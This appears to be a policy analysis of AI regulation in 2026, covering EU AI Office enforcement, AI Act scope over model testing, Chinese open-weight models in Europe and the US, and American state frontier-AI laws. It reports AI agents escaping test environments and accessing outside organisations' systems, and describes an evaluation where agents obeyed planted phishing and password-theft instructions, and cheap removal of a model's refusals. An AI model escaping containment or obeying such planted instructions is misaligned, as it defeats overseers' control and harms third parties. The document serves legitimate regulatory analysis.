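The Commission acts through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Office's powers escalate. Under Article 91, the Office can require any provider of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documents, summaries of training data and similar records. If the answers are not enough, or if its Scientific Panel of independent experts formally warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model. It can appoint experts from the panel to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

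Under Article 93, the Office can require a provider to meet a neglected obligation, reduce a particular risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before it closes the matter.

Article 101 backs these powers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The same 3% cap applies to ignoring a request or refusing access, although Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for those failures. Withdrawal from the EU market could cost a large seller more than a fine. A developer that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose about 3.3% of its yearly revenue if it were off the market for two months.

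According to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool and may turn to formal powers if these fail. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

### The August requests

Reports disagree about when the first formal requests went out and how many companies received them. The best date is August 24, which comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. That date fits Euractiv's August 26 interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which she said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The later date, September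 1, is when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

Virkkunen described two sets of questions, and the usual figure of "more than 30" recipients applies only to the set on copyright. Those companies had to explain how they follow EU copyright rules, and they included developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries. The security questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission had already been talking closely with others. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* combines the two sets, which makes the safety inquiry look broader than it was.

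Virkkunen did not tell Euractiv which companies were on the shorter list. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that she said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. That leaves open whether any Chinese developer was among them.

In its security questions, the Office asked developers how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outside, and how they monitor use after release. According to Constantin, it also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Most of these practices matter both before and after a model goes on sale, so the Office was already asking about development.

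### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on its models had left a test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

The Commission's public tone hardened over the following weeks. On September 11 its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On October 9 dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged those documents insufficient.

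By late November the questions had become specific. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the Commission asked the companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

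The European Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of December 6, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

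Even if proceedings open soon, a penalty could take years. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. X was fined in December 2025, about two years after the case against it began. Frontier developers release several generations of models in that time.

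### How many people enforce the rules

The AI Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Christoph cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, roughly four times either figure. He adds that few independent experts are qualified to assess frontier models, so hiring contractors would only partly help.

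A small staff also has to trust much of what developers report. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the means to check those declarations, for example on computing use and test results. The European Commission (2026) plans to help build EU capacity to evaluate models, which would support the Office.

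The shortage makes the Office less likely to catch a developer that breaks the rules, but it matters less for accidents that are already public. OpenAI and Anthropic told the public what had happened, so the Office did not have to discover it. A developer that kept quiet about a similar escape might never receive a letter. That gives companies a reason to disclose less, unless the penalty for concealment is clearly worse than the penalty for the accident. The Scientific Panel has already told Virkkunen that many incidents may be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

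### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The Act applies when a company places a model on the European market, and several passages suggest that it does not govern a test in California before release. Article 2 exempts work done before release. Article 3 defines placing on the market as first making a model available in the Union, which means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before release.

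Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the disagreement public. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told the outlet that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as Bot Mutiny quotes him. He thinks the law was never written with agents escaping during tests in mind, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an escaped agent into service. The Act's wording also supports him on this point, because it defines putting into service as supplying an AI system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the escape.

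An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the opposite view. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

This is sensible policy, since the case for exempting tests is much weaker once a test harms outsiders, but it is a weak reading of the Act. A factory fire that spreads to the shop next door affects the market but does not put the factory's products on sale. The Commission might instead rely on the rule that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose to gather data, which sounds like something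 planned.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which sets the extra duties for systemic-risk models. Providers must assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The word "development" would add little if the Act covered nothing before release. The Act's preamble also calls for measures along a model's entire lifecycle. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that this lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and includes later development before or after release.

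Other Commission statements support this reading. Its July 2026 cybersecurity plan describes the Act as requiring developers to evaluate advanced models and assess their risks before placing them on the market. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes loss of control among the risks that providers must address, and an agent that leaves its test environment is a fairly clear example. The people who spoke to Bloomberg also thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

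The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU would make the final ruling. It could reconcile the two sets of passages by holding that a developer has no duties for a model it never releases in the EU, but that once it releases the model there, it must show that it handled the risks of development properly, including any escape. This seems the most natural way to give effect to both Article 2 and Article 55, though the Office could then act only after the danger had passed.

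The OpenAI case may depend on whether the models were already on the EU market. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before they were, but Stan describes one of the two models as Sol, the company's flagship. If Europeans could already use that same model in July, the exemption for tests before release would be hard to invoke. In September the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

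OpenAI also notified the EU of the Hugging Face incident under the AI Act, as Euractiv reported. This slightly weakens any argument that the Act did not cover the incident, though a company may file a report out of caution without conceding that it had to. OpenAI could also argue that a fine would punish it retroactively, because it disclosed the incident in July, when the duties applied but the Commission's power to fine had not begun.

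### Pressure from Washington

The US government opposed parts of the EU's approach well before August 2026. In April 2025, its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. That December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies in retaliation for EU digital rules.

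The 2025 trade threats were mainly about taxes and platform laws, and they are not evidence that Washington has intervened in the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries. But the Commission has to expect that a large fine on an American developer could bring similar threats. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* suggests that enforcement could worsen an already tense relationship with the American companies.

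The Commission also has to worry about losing access to models. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds. The Commission had to work out what the order meant for European users, and it warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Virkkunen said the dispute underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. The Commission will find it harder to threaten to withdraw a model after complaining about losing one, especially if European companies depend on it.

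American politics may be making EU enforcement easier. Bot Mutiny reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has also demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents. It would therefore be odd for the US government to call similar questions from the EU an attack on American business. The EU has renewed its push for a global AI agreement since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, writes that the EU had failed to persuade Trump and now hopes his weaker position will help.

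### What is left of the race before release

Each reading of the Act would leave a different part of the race unregulated.

| Reading of the Act | A model escapes during a test and harms an EU company | A model stays in-house and contained | A developer sells nothing in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duties before release | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Duties once an escape affects the EU market | Covered from the escape onwards | Not covered | Covered on paper, but with no sales to block |
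| Duties for the whole lifecycle of a model sold in the EU | Covered if the developer sells that model in the EU | Covered if the developer sells that model in the EU | Not covered |

If Scannell is right, the Act sets a minimum standard for releases but does not affect the competition before them. A developer could spend as little as it liked on containing a model it kept in-house. The Act might even make keeping a model in-house slightly more attractive, because the developer would pay for compliance only on release. Companies still want revenue from their best models, so few would hold one back for this reason alone.

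The official's version would give developers a reason to keep their models contained, but not much reason to test for other dangers or to slow down. Two companies could race as hard as before, as long as their models stayed contained.

Only the lifecycle reading would do much to reduce racing during development. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell in Europe, so each would know that the other might later have to account for how it trained and tested a model. Delaying a European launch would not remove the duty, since the Office could still examine the model's development once it launched there. But the duty applies only if the developer intends, or at least expects, to sell that particular model in Europe. A developer that used a model only to build its successor could argue that the Act never applied to the earlier model.

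That argument might not always succeed. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that runs part of a service for European customers would probably meet this test. A model that helps researchers design its successor is a much harder case, because it can be very useful without being essential to a product or service.

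The wider reading also worsens the problem of foreign rivals, because it adds to the compliance burden of every developer that sells in Europe but not of those that sell only at home. If containment and testing slowed OpenAI and Anthropic by a month, a developer in China with no European customers would gain a month on both.

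## Chinese open-weight models in Europe and the United States

A Chinese developer can have thousands of European users but no paying customers in Europe. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu all publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. A bank in Milan can install one on its own servers and adapt it without paying or notifying the developer. If the developer has no office in Europe and earns almost nothing there, it would lose little if the EU shut it out of the market.

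Chinese laboratories took up open weights early. After Washington restricted chip sales in October 2022 and ChatGPT appeared a month later, many of them built their first models on Meta's open ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says the country has since gone "all in" on open source. Developers who give a model away can still gain a reputation, improvements from outsiders and many users they can charge later.

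### What an open licence excuses

The EU AI Act formally covers these developers because offering a model for download counts as placing it on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company in Hangzhou that posts weights for anyone to download is therefore a provider in the EU.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to firms that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption applies only if anyone can use, change and pass on the model, the provider does not charge for it, and its weights and design are public.

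Some Chinese developers may soon stop meeting those conditions. Newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The Commission's guidelines do not count a licence as free and open-source if it restricts users above a certain size. A developer that starts charging its biggest users could therefore have to provide documents to the EU and appoint a representative there, even if smaller firms can still use the model for free.

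A systemic-risk model gets no exemption, even if its licence is fully open, so its provider must meet all the Act's extra safety duties. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's training has used, or will use, more than 10^25 computing operations.

Efficient training can keep a strong model below that number. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, the basis of the R1 model that made the company famous in January 2025, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Engineers usually estimate training at six operations per parameter per token:

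6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

That is a third of the threshold, so the Act did not presume that the model posed systemic risk, even though it had alarmed people in Silicon Valley. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But it would need good evidence of what the model can do, and the developer may not provide any. Newer Chinese models are larger, and some may have passed the threshold.

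Under Article 54 of the Act, a non-EU provider must appoint a person or firm in the Union as its authorised representative. The written mandate has the representative check that the technical documentation exists, keep a copy for the authorities and respond to the AI Office. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why. The Office therefore has a contact in the Union, but fines for the model's failings still fall on the provider, whose assets may all be in China.

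### When a European firm builds on the model

A firm that only runs a downloaded model does not take on the developer's duties. If it builds the model into a product and sells it, the firm becomes the provider of an AI system, while the developer remains the provider of the model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that duties can then apply to both companies. But the model's provider is responsible for the tests for catastrophic risk, so the European firm does not have to run them when the Chinese developer ignores them.

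A firm that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. For DeepSeek-V3, a third would be about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. Retraining it on a billion tokens of a company's own records would take roughly 2.2 × 10^20, about five thousand times less. Commission officials expected firms to reach the limit "rarely, if at all", according to TechInformed. A firm that did reach it would have to document only its changes.

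This is a reasonable way to protect small European firms from obligations meant for large laboratories. It also lets a company remove a model's refusals, which takes very little computing power, without becoming responsible for the modified model under this part of the Act.

The developer can also try to leave the EU market through its licence terms. Normally, a developer remains the provider even if a company outside the EU puts its model into a product and sells that product in Europe. But according to the law firm Freshfields, if the developer has clearly excluded such use, the company that built the product becomes the model's provider. Tencent's licence for its earlier Hunyuan models excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea. Such a clause takes almost no effort to add, and it moves the duties to a company that cannot redo the training and may know little about how it was done.

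### Signatures, representatives and letters

No Chinese developer was among the first signatories of the code of practice for general-purpose models in August 2025. The European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026 did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax or Tencent.

The leading Chinese developers also did not sign a separate, less demanding EU code on labelling AI-generated content. About 190 organisations had signed it by August 2026, including Meta, which had refused to sign the code for models. Lenovo was the only Chinese company named among them, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Zhang Ying, who wrote the article, argues that signing could help Chinese developers in Europe but might lead Beijing to restrict the export of their best weights, while not signing means case-by-case checks and no say in how the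 rules develop. The developers may also have stayed out simply because a company with little European revenue gains little from signing.

It is not publicly known whether any of them has appointed a representative, and Article 54 does not require a provider to announce the appointment. According to Mätzler, the AI Office expects providers to have appointed one by now and has opened a channel for firms that build on a model to report problems. A European company that cannot get documentation from a Chinese supplier could use that channel, although it might prefer not to draw attention to its own product.

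The requests for information raise the same uncertainty, since Uuk's account names only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Euractiv reported that if a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. But it might never collect the money from a company with no European assets. An order to withdraw the model would not delete the copies that European firms already had.

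### Italy's order against DeepSeek

European authorities have acted against a Chinese developer under other laws. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had by then disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

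The weights remained available on Hugging Face, the American site where most developers post open models. An Italian company could still download R1 and run it without sending its customers' data to China, which was the main problem the regulator had raised. The order dealt with a service that handled personal data and did not address whether the model would help with a cyberattack.

In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as unlawful, saying it sent Germans' data to China without adequate protection. This was another attempt to act through companies that European regulators can reach. App stores are useful for this, but a business that runs the model's weights on its own servers doesn't need them.

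DeepSeek has sometimes made changes to keep a market. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the app in February 2025, and they resumed in April after the company revised its privacy terms. Italy's competition authority closed a separate case in January 2026, when DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can give false answers. Both changes were easy to make, and a seller with little at stake is most likely to meet easy demands. Neither case is evidence that DeepSeek would delay a model for months of testing because a European regulator asked.

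### What the House chairs found

In the United States, the concern is more that American companies have come to rely on Chinese developers than that those developers break the rules. Two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an investigation in April 2026 and published their findings on November 20. They examined Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

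Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes how three companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot, which the public learned only when an outside developer recognised the underlying model. DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 for computing and serving.

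Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with any Chinese developer or had paid one for its models, so a rule based on sales would have had no transaction to block. DoorDash also said that it could replace most of these models almost immediately, though one built into a larger system might take up to six months. The chairs had compared the models to Huawei equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove from American networks. By DoorDash's account, its models would be far easier to replace, but a county hospital without DoorDash's engineers might find it harder.

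The chairs make 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where a model comes from, an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the AI components inside a product), and bans on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. The bans might make American systems safer, but they give Chinese developers no reason to test more, because they apply to Chinese models regardless of test results.

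In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. Broader bills, such as the No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025, would stop agencies across the federal government from buying AI from China and other countries designated as adversaries. The chairs were still recommending a federal bar in November 2026, which suggests that Congress had not enacted one, and any bill it has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January. Another bill, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

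Private companies in the United States remain free to use Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, October 2026) describes the American approach as a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for domestic competitors. The technical defences are meant to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

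### How much people use them

According to the chairs, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading open-model repository in the year before the House investigation ended. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since an automated system may fetch the same model hundreds of times, while Airbnb's assistant, which handles 80,000 exchanges a day, could serve all of the company's customers from a single copy.

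OpenRouter, a company that gives software developers access to many models through one service, published a study of its own traffic in December 2025. Chinese open models averaged about 13% of weekly volume over the previous year, rising from about 1% at the start to nearly 30% in some weeks. These figures are a year old, and OpenRouter's customers switch between models more readily than most businesses. The figures also exclude companies that run a model on their own machines, the group that matters most here.

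European adoption is harder to count, though there are prominent cases. Huxiu reports that Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business and is building Qwen into its software for managing products from design to disposal. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry firms are unwittingly taking on Chinese models inside other open-source software.

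### Measured differences in safety

Switching from American models to Chinese open models would do little to undermine a safety floor if the two were equally safe. The most quoted evidence that the Chinese models are less safe is the claim, repeated by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, that agents built on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions.

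In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's R1-0528 with leading American models. The centre gave AI agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted hostile instructions in the material they read, such as an order to send phishing emails or hand over a user's password. Agents built on R1-0528 followed these instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on the American models. In another test, the centre made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, wording meant to get round a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

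Those gaps are large, and the tests are directly relevant to misuse. But R1-0528 dates from May 2025 and is several generations old, and the evaluator was an agency of a government competing with China. The results also do not show that American law made American models safer, because the models compared came out before California's safety law took effect. The difference must have come mostly from the companies' own choices.

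Open-weight models from any country, including the United States, create a separate problem because anyone with the weights can try to make the model refuse fewer requests. The House chairs cite an assessment of Zhipu's newest open model in which testers cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. A developer that offers its model only over the internet can at least watch for abuse and close accounts.

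Chinese developers have recently begun to publish more about their own testing. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, apparently Chinese ones, of which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. She then describes a change within a few weeks of late 2026:

| Developer | Reported step |
|---|---|
| Tencent | Published an 81-page report on Hy4, including outside evaluations of the most serious risks |
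| DeepSeek | Commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control |
| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Zhipu | Reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages |
| Alibaba | Added safeguards to its flagship and kept a stronger version closed |

Some of these steps are much more useful than others. Moonshot's may still work even if someone removes the model's refusals, because removing refusals does not easily give a model a skill it lacks. Staged release gives a developer time to notice a problem before everyone has the weights. An assessment helps only if the developer is willing to hold a model back after a bad result, and Thorbecke reports no case of a Chinese company doing that because of a foreign law. She attributes the change to the debate abroad and to growing pressure from Beijing.

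### Price or freedom from safety rules

Many American companies have moved work to models that American safety law hardly reaches in practice. If they would have chosen the same models without any minimum safety requirements, the move does not count as leakage.

Companies that use Chinese models mostly cite price and performance. Airbnb said publicly that it relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", as quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). DoorDash's AI laboratory wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 both beat the Anthropic models it had used before and cost less, according to Quartz (2026). Fable 5 is American and Anthropic has an extensive safety programme, so DoorDash was evidently not trying to avoid safety rules. Even the committee chairs accept, in the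 House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), that companies may pick Chinese models because they are capable, cost less and are easy to customise.

Companies that wanted a less careful supplier would be unlikely to say so, but the savings from switching to Chinese models are so large that safety rules are an implausible explanation. Huxiu reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3, which would reduce a €100 bill to €8. Even if safety compliance made up a tenth of the original bill, which is probably far too high an estimate, abolishing every safety rule would only lower it to €90, and Floxy would still switch.

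Other factors explain the price gap better. Anyone can host an open model, so hosting companies compete on price and need not recover the cost of training it. The House chairs add that Chinese developers run at heavy losses with state support, and that they copied capabilities from American models by distillation. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* says that American developers charge fees to recover the cost of data centres and ever larger models. Chinese models are not always cheaper, though. The 2025 government evaluation found that GPT-5-mini, an American model, did comparable work for about a third less than DeepSeek's best model.

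Some Europeans also choose Chinese open-weight models because they fear that Washington will cut off their access to American ones. After an American order briefly took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, downloaded models were attractive because no foreign government could switch them off. That order was based on national security and was not a safety floor. But a safety regulator that suspended a popular model without warning could also drive customers away, and they might not return when the suspension ended.

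Developers could also lose customers if safety rules make their models less useful. A security researcher has a good reason to download a Chinese model if an American one keeps refusing legitimate questions. So does a company that wants to change a model in ways its American supplier forbids. None of the three companies in the House investigation is known to have switched for such a reason. On the available evidence, little of the adoption comes from customers avoiding the effects of safety rules, although stricter rules could change that.

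The number of customers is the wrong measure of the danger from misuse, however, because a single criminal with a capable model can do great harm. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. By September, according to the House chairs, an American developer had reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. People denied access to the American model therefore had to wait only about five months for a comparable one. Anthropic's decision was voluntary, but a law requiring the same restraint would not have made the delay any longer. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to repair their software.

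### Rules for hosts and users

Lawmakers who cannot enforce rules against a foreign developer can regulate the companies that store, run or buy its models. These companies have offices, assets and customers in the lawmakers' country, so they have reason to take penalties seriously.

| Who has the duty | Existing or proposed rule | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | AI Act duties for systemic-risk models | Can change the model before release | Weak if the developer has no assets or revenue in the EU |
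| Model repository | Basic checks on the models it offers | Covers everyone who downloads there | Users can download from a site abroad |
| Cloud company | Security testing of the models it runs | One test serves many customers | Misses firms with their own hardware |
| Business user | A list of AI components, limits in sensitive infrastructure | Reaches companies with the most to lose at home | Costly for small firms, and criminals ignore it |

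Repositories have the lightest duties today. The Commission's guidelines treat the developer that uploads a model as its provider, not the site that hosts it. An article in War on the Rocks, an American security magazine, argues that Congress should extend software liability to the distribution of AI models, but leaves open whether a site like Hugging Face should have to run basic integrity checks. Such checks might catch a tampered file, but they would be much less likely to settle whether a model could help to make a weapon. That takes expensive testing and expert judgement, and Hugging Face hosts far too many models to assess each one this way.

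Cloud companies are better suited to a testing duty because they have technical staff and a commercial relationship with the businesses that use the model, and a few of them serve a large part of the market. The CNAS report recommends that the US Department of Commerce set best practices for security testing by cloud companies that run models from untrusted developers. It also recommends that the department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release. Three days is very little time for a serious evaluation, but a single government test would save hundreds of companies from repeating the work.

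A duty on business users would reach firms like Airbnb, which cannot easily leave the American market. It could also influence Chinese developers indirectly. If banks could use only models with published results from an independent test, a developer that wanted banks as users would have a reason to commission such a test, as Tencent has already done. This would work better if the rule applied to models from every country, so that a Chinese developer could meet it. A later CNAS (2026) commentary also opposes a ban, but recommends combining better evidence about the risks with direct action to weaken China's developers.

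Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being free to download, and the House chairs mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to them. A Chinese developer that sold access over the internet could lose European customers and would not qualify for the open-source exemption. The AI Act would then give the EU the same kind of leverage over it as over OpenAI, in proportion to its European sales. Models already released would stay in circulation but gradually fall behind newer ones.

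Rules for hosts and users are least effective against deliberate attackers, who will not comply with requirements such as listing their AI components. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House chairs, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. To make that attack harder, DeepSeek would have had to remove the model's dangerous abilities before releasing it, or not release the weights.

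## American state laws, the White House accord and the argument from China

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that put safety duties on the developers of frontier models, but Congress has passed no equivalent. California's law has been in force since January 2026. The other two start on January 1, 2027, although Illinois gives developers a further year before they need safety frameworks and outside audits. Critics say such laws hold back American companies and leave Chinese ones alone. The texts are less one-sided than that, but in practice their thresholds and penalties favour Chinese developers.

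### Whom the state laws cover

New York and Illinois share California's threshold of 10^26 training operations for a frontier model. All three laws define a class of large frontier developers, companies that have trained such a model and, with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller ones have lighter duties, such as publishing a short report with each new model.

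The laws differ more on territory, registration and audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them on these points and on fines.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording on territory | None | Covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state" | Large developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State" |
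| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's law does not state its territorial reach. However, California courts generally presume that a state law does not apply outside the state, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A court would probably apply the law to a model that Californians can use, but might refuse to apply it to one trained and kept in Hangzhou. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that Governor Gavin Newsom presented the law as a blueprint beyond California's borders. That expresses a hope that others will copy the law, but gives California no power over them.

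The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, mentions territory only in the registration clause. Latham & Watkins nevertheless reads the whole law as applying only to developers with some activity in Illinois.

Releasing open weights could count as such activity. Under the California and Illinois definitions, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, modify or copy. Chinese developers post their weights on Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York, so they would struggle to argue that they deploy no models in the state.

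All three laws cover OpenAI, which has the required revenue and models, and users in every state. The company evidently agrees, since Crowell & Moring reports that on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit the three laws.

DeepSeek is a harder case because training its V3 model took only about a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. A model of the same design would need roughly 450 trillion tokens of training data to reach it. Newer Chinese models are larger, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so one of DeepSeek's models may eventually exceed the threshold.

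DeepSeek would then face the revenue test. It gives its weights away, so it may earn far less than its fame suggests. But the revenue of affiliates counts too, and AGORA's copy of California's law defines affiliates to include companies under common control, so the state could try to add the revenue of High-Flyer, the hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder. If the total still fell short of $500 million, DeepSeek would have to publish reports on its models and disclose serious incidents, but the state could not fine it for failing to do so, because the penalty clause names only large frontier developers.

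Alibaba has revenue far above $500 million, so it would become a large frontier developer as soon as one of its models passed the computing threshold.

New York's original law would have covered Chinese developers more effectively. It applied to models distilled from a frontier model, which the House committee chairs say some Chinese models are. It also identified large developers by their spending on computing power, with no revenue test, so a laboratory with high costs and few sales was more likely to qualify. Lawmakers dropped both provisions in March 2026, when they brought the law closer to California's. The change simplified compliance for American companies but also made the law easier for Chinese companies to avoid.

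Even a developer that meets every threshold has little to fear from the fines. California's attorney general has to sue to collect one, and the law gives the state no power to take a model off the market. Lost profit therefore drops out of the inequality for whether a foreign developer complies, leaving only the expected fine and the cost of compliance. Illinois makes registration a condition of operating there, but the engrossed bill sets the penalty for not registering at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. That is $365,000 a year before fees, which Alibaba could treat as a minor expense, and Illinois might not be able to collect it.

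OpenAI could afford these fines too, but it has other reasons to comply, including its reputation and its dealings with American governments. Those reasons matter much less to a company in Hangzhou.

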